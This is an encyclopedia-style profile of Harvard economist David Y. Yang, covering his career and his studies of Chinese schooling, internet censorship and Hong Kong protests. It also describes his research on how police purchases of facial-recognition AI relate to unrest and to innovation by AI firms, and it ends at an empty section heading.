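# David Y. Yang: economist of Chinese politics, state surveillance and AI

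## Yang's training, academic posts and honors

David Y. Yang (杨宇凡) is an economist at Harvard University who studies what keeps authoritarian regimes stable and what changes them. Most of his evidence comes from China. He is the Yvonne P. L. Lui Professor of Economics and directs Harvard's Center for History and Economics.

People concerned with AI read Yang mainly for his research on how the Chinese state buys and uses it. In a September 2023 interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions*, he said that political economists had believed for about half a century that non-democratic regimes could not be at the frontier of innovation. This belief was reassuring because it implied that technical progress would favor democracies. His paper *AI-tocracy* challenges it by presenting AI as a possible exception, a technology that helps a regime keep power and that the regime's data help improve.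 The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense and security think tank, lists AI and national security as his area of expertise in *David Y Yang*.

Yang turned to AI fairly late in his research. He first worked on older means of control, such as schooling and censorship, asking whether they made people less likely to turn against the regime and how anyone could tell. He later asked the same questions about AI.

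### Four terms

Yang's field is political economy, the study of how political power and economic behavior shape each other. A political economist might ask whether an approaching election changes what a government spends, or whether a recession leads people to protest. In the 1800s, American universities taught all of economics under the name "political economy", as a branch of philosophy, according to a departmental history from Harvard University. Today it is one of twelve specialties the department lists on its website.

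An autocracy, or authoritarian regime, is a political system in which people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. This definition is deliberately narrow, so an autocracy may have a growing economy, a capable civil service and a population that largely approves of it. Much of Yang's work concerns whether that approval is sincere and whether the regime itself produced it, which are open questions in any given case.

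In a field experiment, researchers assign a treatment at random to people in their ordinary lives and compare them with people who did not get it. Random assignment matters a great deal in studies of political belief. Suppose a researcher finds that Chinese readers of foreign news trust their government less than other Chinese do. The news may have lowered their trust, or people with little trust may have gone looking for foreign news. If the researcher chooses at random who gets access, the two groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the access. No researcher can randomly assign a revolution or a change of ruler, so for the largest questions about regimes, economists have to look for events that resemble random assignment.

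Yang held a postdoctoral post at the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Economists adopted field experiments widely through research on poverty, and J-PAL is a center of that movement. Its co-founders Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics with Michael Kremer for this experimental approach, according to J-PAL's *About us* page.

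A working paper is a research paper circulated before a journal publishes it. Publication in economics can take years, so researchers read and cite working papers in the meantime, though the numbers sometimes change before the final version. The best-known American series belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. *David Y. Yang*, a page on the citation index CitEc, lists 19 papers by Yang in that series.

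### Upbringing, education and dissertation

Yang grew up in China. When the Crimson asked what had drawn him to political economy, he said his own experience was a large part of the answer: "I did not realize the censorship, the propaganda." The remark fits his later research. If people can live under censorship without noticing it, asking them whether it affects them will reveal little, and a researcher needs some way to compare them with people who live without it.

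Yang does not think China requires its own economics. He told the Crimson that economists like to think there is nothing unique about the context. On this view, people in China face different consequences for their actions but do not want fundamentally different things. This is a working assumption rather than a finding, and treating results from China as evidence about autocracies in general depends on it.

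Yang earned a B.A. in statistics and a B.S. in business administration from the University of California, Berkeley, according to *David Yang*, his profile at Harvard's Salata Institute. He then completed a doctorate in economics at Stanford University in 2018.

Yang's dissertation, *Essays on the behavioral political economy of authoritarian regimes: historical and contemporary evidence from China*, is a collection of studies. "Behavioral" refers to how people actually form beliefs and make choices, including where they depart from the perfectly informed, calculating person assumed in older economic models. Ran Abramitzky, an economic historian, and Matthew Gentzkow, who is known for work on the economics of media, supervised the dissertation. The other committee members were B. Douglas Bernheim, Pascaline Dupas and Muriel Niederle, whose specialties include behavioral, development and experimental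 economics.

Yang (2018), in *Essays on the behavioral political economy of authoritarian regimes*, set out to explain the stability of such regimes through three forces:

- historical experience, meaning what citizens have lived through and how the regime reinterprets it for them;
- indoctrination, chiefly in schools;
- media censorship.

He examined how each force affected citizens' political beliefs, attitudes, preferences and behavior. He presents the seven decades of Communist rule as a history of information control, from tight control through gradual reform and opening to the internet age. Overall, he finds that the regime is "often effective" when it reinterprets history, indoctrinates pupils and censors the media.

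Studies of citizens can show the first part of the finding, that a policy changed what people believe or do. The second part, that this made the regime more stable, is a further inference. The Communist Party has governed China continuously since 1949, so there is no Chinese case in which the regime gave up control of schools or the press and then survived or fell. Yang's later research on protest bears more directly on the second part, because protest is one way a regime becomes unstable.

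Yang was publishing before he graduated. "Curriculum and Ideology", a study of schooling with Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen, Noam Yuchtman and Y. Jane Zhang, appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in April 2017. By the end of 2018 he had two more papers forthcoming, an experiment on protest in Hong Kong in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the censorship experiment he had run with Chen in the *American Economic Review*. The Shorenstein Center's *David Yang*, a profile from his postdoctoral years, lists all three papers. Economists usually count all three journals among the five most selective in the discipline. Cantoni, Yuchtman and Zhang wrote further papers with him on Hong Kong, and Yuchtman also worked with him on AI.

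### From postdoctoral fellow to professor

Yang was a Prize Fellow in Economics, History, and Politics at Harvard from 2018 to 2020. The Center for History and Economics' *Prize Fellows* lists two others who started in 2018: Gabriel Kreindler, now also in Harvard's economics department, and Kalyani Ramnath. Harvard founded the program in 2011 to support young scholars working within and across the three disciplines, with a preference for questions of lasting importance to understanding economic change, according to the announcement in the Business History Conference's *New Prize Fellowship in Economics, History, and Politics*. The fellowships initially ran for three years.

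The fellowship probably also accounts for his time at MIT. According to the Center for History and Economics at Harvard, the program invites fellows to join the Center, J-PAL at MIT, or both, and fellows in economics usually have their offices at J-PAL. So the biographies that call him a "postdoctoral fellow at J-PAL" and those that call him a "Prize Fellow" seem to describe the same appointment. For part of this time he also had a faculty title. PEDL, a research program on private enterprise in low-income countries, listed him as an assistant professor at Harvard and a postdoctoral fellow at J-PAL.

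He has since risen from assistant professor to associate professor to full professor in Harvard's economics department. Harvard generally grants tenure only to full professors. J-PAL's *David Yang* still lists him as an associate professor. By the academic year 2025–2026 he held the Yvonne P. L. Lui chair, a professorship supported by a donor's gift, according to Harvard University's *Faculty*. Harvard's public profiles don't say when he received it.

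During these years he also worked on subjects unrelated to autocracy. In 2020 he published two papers on the coronavirus pandemic in the United States, both of which Fairbank Center's *David Yang* lists among his selected publications. One, with his former supervisor Gentzkow and others, compared social distancing among Republicans and Democrats. The other, with Marcella Alsan, Stefanie Stantcheva and David Cutler, examined disparities among American adults in reported infection, knowledge of the disease and behavior. He also won a grant to study civil liberties during health and economic crises, a subject closer to his usual work.

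Yang told the Crimson that fieldwork in China had become harder because the government does not like outsiders coming to conduct surveys. But the government also keeps enormous records. He said its database of purchases is often far more comprehensive than those of richer democracies, even though some of the contracts may reveal things the government is not proud of. His early experiments had depended on reaching people directly, while his later studies of AI draw on those purchase records.

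### Honors and present roles

Yang's first honor came before he left Stanford, when *The Review of Economic Studies*, a leading journal, chose him for its 2018 tour. Each May since 1989, the journal has sent some of the most promising new doctoral graduates in economics and finance to present their research at three or four European universities. It chooses them at about the time universities are hiring. According to the journal's *Tours*, the audiences consist of the local hosts' guests and members of the editorial board. Yang was one of seven graduates who spoke at the Prague stop, where he presented the censorship experiment to more than 170 guests from 25 countries. CERGE-EI's *The Review of Economic Studies Tour 2018* (2018) lists Esther Duflo, Raj Chetty and Susan Athey among earlier speakers. All three later won the Clark Medal, the main American prize for economists under forty.

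In 2020 the NBER appointed him a Faculty Research Fellow, its usual rank for early-career scholars, which gives him access to its meetings and working paper series. From 2021 to 2023 he was a CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholar, according to CIFAR's *David Y. Yang*. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs long-term programs for researchers from different disciplines and countries, and the Global Scholars are its early-career members. Yang joined the program called Innovation, Equity, & the Future of Prosperity. Biographies as recent as 2026 still list him as a current Global Scholar, though CIFAR dates the end of the appointment to 2023.

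He is also a fellow of the Bureau for Research and Economic Analysis of Development (BREAD), a network of development economists, and an affiliated professor of J-PAL. His disclosures of outside work include editorial services for the *Review of Economic Studies*, the *Economic Journal* and the *Journal of the European Economic Association*. They do not specify his role, which could be anything from assessing single manuscripts to deciding what a journal publishes.

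Yang's main administrative post is director of the Center for History and Economics, which had earlier hosted him as a fellow. The Center welcomed him as "the new Director" in an undated notice. The notice appears in the Center's news between an item on a 2023 prize and several on 2025 prizes, which suggests that he took over sometime between 2023 and 2025. He held the post by May 2026.

Harvard's website also lists a second director, the historian Emma Rothschild. The heading of Harvard University's *Emma Rothschild* gives her title as "Director, Center for History and Economics", while the text below describes her as director of the *Joint* Center for History and Economics. According to the Center for History and Economics, the Joint Center spans Harvard, Magdalene College at the University of Cambridge, and Sciences Po in Paris, and the Harvard Center is one of its three bases. Rothschild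 used the longer title for herself in Harvard Law School's *Emma Rothschild*, a profile for 2026–2027. The historian Sunil Amrith earlier became a director of the Harvard Center while Rothschild directed the Joint Center. Yang therefore most likely runs the Harvard Center and Rothschild the Joint Center, and the heading on her page is probably a shortened or outdated title.

The Joint Center began at Harvard in 2007 to promote research on subjects that matter to both historians and economists, whose disciplines had drifted apart. Rothschild recalled in Harvard Magazine's *Economic History uses quantitative methods to understand past social networks* (2014) that economic history had been "very much out of fashion" among historians in the 1990s and early 2000s. The Harvard Center runs workshops, seminars and student exchanges with Cambridge, and hosts the prize fellowships. Yang is a natural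 choice to lead it because he treats the years since 1949 as a continuous history of information control.

Yang's latest honor is the 2025 Junior Research Prize of the SCOR-PSE Chair, which he and Ernest Liu of Princeton University received on May 12, 2026 for their paper "International Power". The SCOR Foundation for Science, set up by the French reinsurer SCOR, and the Paris School of Economics created the chair in 2017 to support research on macroeconomic risk, especially on rare events that are hard to model. In SCOR Foundation for Science's *SCOR-PSE Chair, Macroeconomic Risk* (2026), the foundation's chairman, Pierre-André Chiappori, called the paper "particularly insightful and timely". The paper is about the leverage that trade gives some countries over others even as it makes all of them more efficient, according to Princeton University's *Ernest Liu Awarded SCOR-PSE Junior Research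 Prize* (2026). It came out in the NBER series in 2025, and EconPapers' *Details about David Y. Yang* lists a second paper on international politics, "A Network Approach to Geopolitics", under 2026. Yang also continues to study domestic Chinese politics. "Laboratories of Autocracy", another working paper from 2025, maps how China's central and local governments make policy.

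## Experiments on schooling, censorship and protest

Yang made his name with four studies of university students, two in mainland China and two in Hong Kong. They cover schooling and censorship, which were also subjects of his dissertation, and then protest. Three are field experiments. The other, which is the earliest, uses a change in government policy that closely resembled an experiment.

### Schooling

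Between 2004 and 2010, every Chinese province except Shanghai introduced new high school textbooks, a few provinces at a time. The government said openly that it wanted the new politics books to shape students' beliefs. Students were to learn that the government follows the law, that China has its own "socialist democracy" under the Communist Party's leadership, and that markets need the state to correct them. The government also hoped to foster a national identity across ethnic groups and more concern for the environment. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones.

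Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, tested whether this worked. Davide Cantoni is an economist at the University of Munich, and Yuyu Chen is at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management. Noam Yuchtman was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and later moved to the London School of Economics. Y. Jane Zhang was at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and later moved to the University of New South Wales.

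The five had circulated a working paper version three years earlier (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2014). Chen worked with Yang from then until at least 2019. Cantoni, Yuchtman and Zhang were still writing with Yang in April 2022, when the group released *The Fundamental Determinants of Protest Participation*, on the traits associated with protesting in Hong Kong.

In 2013, Yang and his coauthors surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. Students who entered high school just before their province's switch used the old textbooks for all three years, while those who entered a year later used only the new ones. Attitudes may also change from one year to the next for other reasons, so the researchers used a method called difference in differences. Suppose province A switches in 2008 and province B in 2009. Students who entered in 2008 trust officials more than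 those who entered in 2007, by 5 points in A and 1 point in B. Whatever raised trust in B probably affected A too, so the estimated effect of the new textbooks is the remaining 4 points.

Richer provinces tended to switch earlier, so the timing wasn't random. The method doesn't require random timing, but it does assume that attitudes in the provinces would otherwise have moved in parallel. The results held when the authors allowed for differences in income and for a separate trend in each province. About 94% of the students picked the textbook cover that the authors expected from their province and year.

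Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common and less effective. They rated China as more democratic but were more doubtful about leaving decisions to ordinary people, and more skeptical of free markets. These shifts were mostly between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation, which is modest for any one person. On the typical survey question, an estimated 8% of students who would otherwise have rejected a view came to hold it because of the books. This is at the upper end of an earlier estimate for the effect of Fox News on American voters.

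The books did not have their intended effect in other areas. Students' views on national and ethnic identity did not change detectably, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, if it changed at all. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, which fits their doubts about markets, but they were about as politically active as the others.

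Yang and his coauthors tried to avoid measuring only which answers students had learned to give, so they asked for opinions in a form unlike exam questions, and the answers varied widely. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise, so the new textbooks had not simply made students more agreeable. A larger weakness is that only 18.6% of the undergraduates completed the survey. The researchers later recruited 347 students who had not taken part, and found effects in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. The results on trust in officials and on markets held up well, but those on the judgment of ordinary people did not.

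### Censorship

China's Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, is fairly easy to get around. When Chen and Yang began their next study, the tools for doing so cost at most about $25 a month and some were free. Yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang asked whether people would read uncensored news if they could, and whether it would change their minds. The paper's subtitle, "1984 or Brave New World?", alludes to the critic Neil Postman's contrast between George Orwell, who feared that books would be banned, and Aldous Huxley, who feared that nobody would want to read them.

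The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research center. Chen and Yang (2018), a late manuscript, gives the details. The two economists randomly divided 1,800 university students in Beijing into groups. A control group kept using the censored internet. The other students received a free tool for bypassing the firewall for 18 months, and some of them also received modest rewards, for four months, for visiting Western news sites. Chen and Yang could see which foreign websites the students with the tool visited, so they did not have to rely on self-reports. They surveyed the students repeatedly over the 18 months.

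Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the tool, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites.

Students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and by the end about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. This is also the best evidence on why the others had not been reading it. Four months of rewards did not make foreign news safer to read, so if fear had been the main obstacle, students should have stopped when the money did. Instead, they came to trust the foreign outlets more and were willing to pay more for access. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of news they had never seen.

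Reading it taught the students more about events that Chinese media had censored and made them more pessimistic about the country's growth and stock market. They also trusted the government less, were less satisfied with its performance and more often wanted its institutions to change. More of them planned to attend graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest. On a ranking that combined all these measures, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

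Such knowledge spread from students to their roommates. When a student actively read foreign news and knew of a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

Chen and Yang put these figures into a simple model of the student population. The spread of news depends on how many people have access, how many of those read it and how often they pass it on. Few students read foreign news without encouragement, so giving many more of them access adds few readers, and those readers inform few others. Censorship can therefore survive even when many people gain access. But if every student in the model receives encouragement as well as access, enough of them start reading for the whole student population to become informed.

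Yang drew the practical lesson in an interview with the American Economic Association: "We need to tell people where to look." But the model assumes that the government does not react, and it probably would if it saw millions of students reading foreign news. It already cut off some of the cheaper tools during the annual session of the national legislature. The experiment also measured transmission only between roommates, so it may understate how far news travels.

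### Would you march if everyone else did?

Uncensored news made students in Beijing more critical of their government but did not make them plan to protest. To study the decision to protest, Yang, Cantoni, Yuchtman and Zhang turned to Hong Kong, where marching was still legal. Hong Kong's democracy supporters marched every July 1, the anniversary of the territory's return to China in 1997. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill, and the city's government withdrew it.

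Economists disagree about how people respond when they expect others to protest. Most recent theories have treated protests as strategic complements, meaning that people are more inclined to join if they expect a bigger crowd. A larger protest may be more likely to succeed, and each marcher may be less likely to be arrested. An older view treats protests as strategic substitutes, meaning that people are less inclined to join if they expect more others to do so.

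A simple example shows how substitutes can arise. Suppose it takes four people to carry a large banner at a march. A student values seeing the banner there at 10 points, and the time, heat and risk of going are worth minus 3 points to her. If she expects exactly three others to help, the banner will appear only if she goes, so she gains 7 points by going. If she expects six others, the banner will appear without her, so she stays home. If she expects only one other, the banner will fail even with her help, so she also stays home, but news that two more people were coming would bring her out. News of more helpers can therefore make the same student more or less willing to go, depending on how many she expected at first.

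In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested whether students' beliefs about how many others would protest affected their own decision to join the march of July 1, 2016. A week before the march, they asked HKUST students whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought planned to go. Accurate guesses earned a small bonus. The true share was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a random two-thirds of the students, and two weeks after the march they asked all the students whether they had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who completed all three steps and had grown up in Hong Kong.

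The same figure was encouraging news to some students and discouraging to others, so an average over everyone could have hidden the effect. Students who had guessed too low raised their forecast of actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points when they learned the truth, compared with similar students who did not. Those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points. Their own attendance moved the opposite way:

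| First guess | Did not hear the true figure | Heard the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) |

Participation in this march was a strategic substitute: students were less likely to march when they learned that more classmates planned to go than they had thought, and more likely to when they learned that fewer did.

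Only 37 students in the sample marched, so a few more marchers in the smallest group would have weakened the result considerably. The effect is statistically strong among students who had guessed too high, but only marginally significant among the others. Still, the results from these two separate tests agree. Some students may have lied about marching, but those who thought the researchers wanted a particular answer would probably have followed the crowd, which would have produced the opposite pattern. The researchers also checked how candid the students were by comparing direct questions with a method that hid each person's answer. Students admitted to supporting Hong Kong's independence about as often either way, and concealed only their support for political violence.

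The paper gives three possible reasons for the result, with suggestive evidence for each. First, a show of strength may need only a certain number of people, and altruistic students were indeed more likely to march. Second, students believed that a larger protest was more likely to provoke a government crackdown, so a big crowd could seem more dangerous. Third, marching in a small crowd may be a stronger sign of a person's commitment. Students who turned out after learning that the march would be smaller than they had expected tended to have friends strongly opposed to the authorities.

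These reasons fit a long-running movement under a government that tolerates small protests. Decisions to protest are complements when people are more likely to join if they expect others to. Cantoni and colleagues expect this to be more common in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail. Where all protest is illegal and a crackdown is nearly certain, a larger crowd mainly offers protection.

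### Why people come back

A protest movement that lasts for years needs people to march more than once. People who have marched before are more likely to march again, but this may be because they were more committed to begin with. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) separates the effect of attending a protest from that of prior commitment. Leonardo Bursztyn, an economist at the University of Chicago, joined the Hong Kong group for this study.

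Before the 2017 march, the researchers offered randomly chosen HKUST students HK$350 to spend about five minutes there collecting information on the size of the crowd. They made some of the other students a similar offer to count passengers in metro stations on another weekend, to check whether the money itself made a difference, and it did not seem to. They also divided students into 98 groups, mostly by major and year of study, and varied the share of each group that received the protest offer from none to three-quarters.

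Among the 849 students with complete data, the offer raised attendance in 2017 by about 10 percentage points, from a base of around 1%. A year later, when no payment was offered, attendance among the same students was still about 5 points higher. This suggests that marching once made people more likely to march again.

But the later effect depended on how many of their classmates had also received the offer. The offer raised attendance in 2018 by about 8 percentage points in groups where three-quarters of students had received it and by about 3 points where half had. It had no effect where only one student had received it. In 2017 the offer had worked equally well in all of these groups, so the difference must have developed after that march.

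New friendships are the most likely explanation. Students who received the offer along with many classmates more often reported new or closer friendships with politically active people, and were also the most likely to carry out a plan to march. But the researchers asked about friendships only after the 2018 march, so some may have resulted from marching again. They found no convincing sign that the students' political views had changed, though those estimates are imprecise. Yuchtman told the American Economic Association that a movement builds lasting commitment "through social groups".

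Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that friends and strangers affect turnout differently, which would reconcile this result with the 2016 experiment, in which students stayed home when they expected more people to march. A large crowd of strangers makes one more marcher seem less necessary, while friends make the day more enjoyable and easier to organize.

The design raises an ethical question because the researchers gave students a reason to attend a protest against an authoritarian government. The researchers answer that university ethics boards approved the study, that the marches were legal and had always been peaceful, and that the study changed total turnout by only about 0.1%. Nobody faced charges over either march. That defense holds for 2017 and 2018, but the same design would be much harder to justify now that Beijing's national security law for Hong Kong, which took effect in mid-2020,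 is in place.

### Students and everyone else

All four studies rely on students at selective universities, and some of their results apply to other people better than others. The finding on demand for news probably applies widely, because young, educated people in the capital should be among the most likely in China to seek out foreign news. If they ignore it when it is free, most other people probably would too. It is harder to guess how much such news would change an older reader's views.

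The textbooks' effect on Peking University students could be larger or smaller than their effect on students elsewhere. Peking University students learned their schoolbooks unusually well, which would make the effect larger, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which would make them harder to persuade.

The protest results, which come from students, are the least certain to generalize. Students were central to Hong Kong's democracy movement, so their decisions matter in themselves. But someone with a job and children has more to lose from an arrest, and may have no group like a university class where they can make politically active friends.

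The studies also provide little evidence about what the state does when people protest. In Hong Kong, the researchers measured how likely students thought a crackdown was, but not how the police chose whom to watch or arrest. The censorship model holds the government's behavior fixed.

This gap also matters for the theory of protest. One reason to expect protest decisions to be strategic complements is that a large crowd hides the people in it. If the authorities can identify each face, a crowd protects people less, and they may stay home even when they expect many others to march. Testing this requires evidence on the state itself, such as what local governments buy after unrest.

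## State data, facial recognition and unrest: the turn to AI

Yang's research on AI shifts from studying protesters to studying the state, and it bears on the older belief that autocracies cannot lead in innovation. In a 2023 interview with The Harvard Crimson, Yang gave two reasons why AI might be an exception. AI is a technology for prediction, which is useful to a regime that wants to know what its citizens will do, and it needs a lot of data, which a surveillance state collects and may be willing to share with firms.

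In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) connect this work to Yang's earlier studies of textbooks and censorship, which they place in a period when autocracies secured obedience by controlling information. They argue that with AI, a state can also monitor and predict what people do, and reward or punish them accordingly.

Yang's coauthors on AI include Noam Yuchtman, who had worked with him on Hong Kong, and Martin Beraja, an economist at MIT who also studies how governments should respond to automation. Andrew Kao was a research assistant on the group's first AI paper and a coauthor of the second, which came out while he was a doctoral student at Harvard. The papers list their authors alphabetically, as is usual in economics, so the order does not reflect how much each contributed.

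### Police data and commercial software

Chinese police forces buy facial-recognition AI from private firms, which often work with the police's own images. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million images. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether access to police images also helps firms make products for private customers, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store. The paper began as a working paper in 2020 and appeared in print in 2023.

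In theory, a police contract could either increase or reduce a firm's commercial output. A firm that trains an algorithm on police video can also adapt it for shops, and the firm may learn to handle large datasets. But its engineers cannot work on retail software while they are working for the police.

Yang and his co-authors matched 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms with nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They measured the firms' output by counting new products and major upgrades in a government software register. A neural network, trained on 13,000 products they had labeled by hand, then sorted the software by type of customer. It was about 72% accurate, so the count of commercial products contains a fair amount of error.

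The researchers could not see how much data each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of surveillance cameras. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the prefecture, an administrative area smaller than a province, had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident at the time, and "data-scarce" otherwise. More cameras per person record the same face more often, which makes the video better for training.

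They then used triple differences, an extension of the difference-in-differences method from the textbook study. In a made-up example, firm A wins a data-rich contract in 2015 and adds six commercial products over the next three years, while firms still without a contract add two. A's contract seems to have added four products. Firm B wins a data-scarce contract in 2016 and adds five products over the next three years, but the industry is growing faster by then and firms without a contract add three. B's contract seems to have added two. Both firms gained money, reputation and police contacts, but A gained more data, so the estimated effect of the additional data is the difference between the two contracts' effects, which is two products.

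In the study, firms with data-rich contracts produced about 1.9 more commercial products over three years than firms with data-scarce ones, a difference equal to 20.2% of their output before the contract. They also produced 2.9 more products for government. Commercial output rose by about 5.8 products even after data-scarce contracts, so the additional data account for less than half of the growth after data-rich ones.

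The police did not award these contracts at random. Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and had already made more software. But output in the two groups had been growing at similar rates before the contracts. The estimate also held up after adjusting for the firms' age, funding and earlier output, and after leaving out Beijing and Shanghai. A larger weakness is that cameras are only a stand-in for data. Some firms may not have been allowed to reuse the images, though Yang and his co-authors point out that these firms could still have reused an algorithm trained on them.

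More software does not necessarily benefit society. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth while distorting innovation and infringing on civil liberties.

### The cycle in *AI-tocracy*

The first paper left open whether the software helps the police control unrest and whether firms benefit from contracts that the police sign for that purpose. The group took up both questions in "AI-tocracy", a 2021 working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2023. The title refers to a cycle in which AI helps an autocracy suppress unrest and the autocracy's purchases help AI firms innovate.

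To measure unrest, the authors used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 relevant events in China from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands on the government and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Censorship could have hidden some events, but the authors say that China's censors generally do not target news of local unrest. They also found similar numbers in other sources, including Radio Free Asia.

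When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits were going into desk jobs.

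Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the paper uses the weather as an instrument, which affects unrest but should not affect police purchases in any other way. When people are protesting in several parts of China on the same day, a storm may keep people at home in one city while those in a dry city go out. An algorithm selected the combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. Police purchases also rose after unrest predicted this way, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This estimate depends partly on how the algorithm happens to divide the data, and the median over 100 divisions was 0.24.

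Testing whether the purchases reduce unrest is harder because police buy more AI where there has been unrest, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause protests. Yang and his coauthors examined how prefectures responded to weather that makes unrest more likely. Such weather had less effect where the police had already bought a lot of AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in earlier AI purchases reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI and cameras together reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference.

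AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the result arose because prefectures with more police AI were better governed. But Yang and his co-authors could treat the weather as random, but not the purchases of AI, and their basic estimate is only marginally significant, though it becomes stronger when they adjust for population. They found that neither police hiring nor local leaders' chances of promotion explained the result, but they did not test for differences in the number of informers. The data also do not show whether the police arrested organizers or whether people stayed home because cameras could identify them in a crowd.

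The last part of the study follows firms after their first "politically motivated" contract. The authors define this as a police contract from a prefecture that had above-median unrest in the previous quarter, so they infer the motive from the timing. They compare these firms with firms that had no contract, then use triple differences to compare them with firms that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The table shows how many more products the firms with politically motivated contracts had made after two years.

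| Comparison | All software | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| With firms that had no contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| With firms that had non-police contracts | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| With the same firms, adjusting for firm size and contract value | 4.0 (not significant) | 2.0 (not significant) |
| With the same adjustment, using unrest predicted from the weather | 4.1 | 1.6 |

The adjusted estimates are less than half as large as those above them. The authors argue that adjusting for a contract's value removes too much, because money is one way a contract helps a firm innovate. That is fair, but it also means some of the effect may come from money rather than police data.

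Firms with politically motivated contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with non-police contracts. The authors treat exports as a sign that a firm has reached the technological frontier. But all 7,837 firms together made only 176 export deals, and the authors acknowledge that most of the new software was a small advance. They found no sign that the contracts harmed other facial-recognition firms, but could not tell whether they drew resources away from other kinds of AI.

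Chinese governments also support AI firms as investors. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced 1,863 government venture capital funds with total capital of $912 billion, which had put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms by 2023. Before the investment, firms backed by private funds had made about three times as much software as those backed by government funds, but the government-backed firms then increased their output faster, by around 500%. Where a firm received both kinds of money, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. Private investors were also more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund, so they may have treated the choice as a sign of official support. These patterns do not prove that the funds caused the growth. The researchers caution that the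 returns may not justify the spending, and that giving officials so much discretion invites corruption.

### Surveillance and dissent after 2020

A 2026 GeekWire opinion column on AI and democracy cited *AI-tocracy* in support of the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that AI allows total surveillance without the large numbers of informers it used to require. Beraja and colleagues make a more limited claim. They say that AI provides part of China's capacity for coercion, but they do not consider it the main source of the country's political stability.

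In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an essay published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that AI one-sidedly favors autocracies. They point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising even as digital control has deepened. In 2022, protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country despite censorship and cameras. They argue that surveillance makes organizing harder but does not remove grievances such as unpaid wages or seized land, and may even create new ones by reducing trust in the government. They expect AI to matter most in countries that are still becoming autocratic, because it gives those governments a shortcut to controls that China spent decades building.

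The PRIO essay does not mention *AI-tocracy*, but the two can be reconciled. Yang and his coauthors estimated unrest relative to the level the weather would otherwise have produced. Dissent can rise nationwide while police software still prevents some of it, and Carrozza and colleagues accept that this may be happening. But their evidence counts against reading *AI-tocracy* as showing that AI makes the regime secure. The paper's data on unrest end in 2020, before the 2022 protests, when anger was unusually widespread.

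Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a more technical criticism in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They argue that no improvement in AI can free a regime from choosing between false alarms and missed threats. Suppose that ten people in a population of one million are real threats and that a system is 99% accurate. It will probably find nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either ignore most of the alerts or create new opponents by harassing thousands of people. Citizens also learn to avoid detection, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

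This is a strong objection to the hope of predicting who will become a dissident. It is a weaker objection to facial recognition, which police can use after a protest to identify people who were there. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves say that AI is much better at confirming the identity of a known suspect than at picking out unknown future offenders. Their point about adaptation is a bigger problem for Yang's result, because the effect he and his coauthors measured may have weakened if protesters have since learned to wear masks and organize offline.

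The data are public, so other researchers can check the estimates. The estimated effect on unrest would benefit most from an independent test with more recent data, because it is statistically the weakest part of the cycle and the part critics dispute most.

### Language models and other regimes

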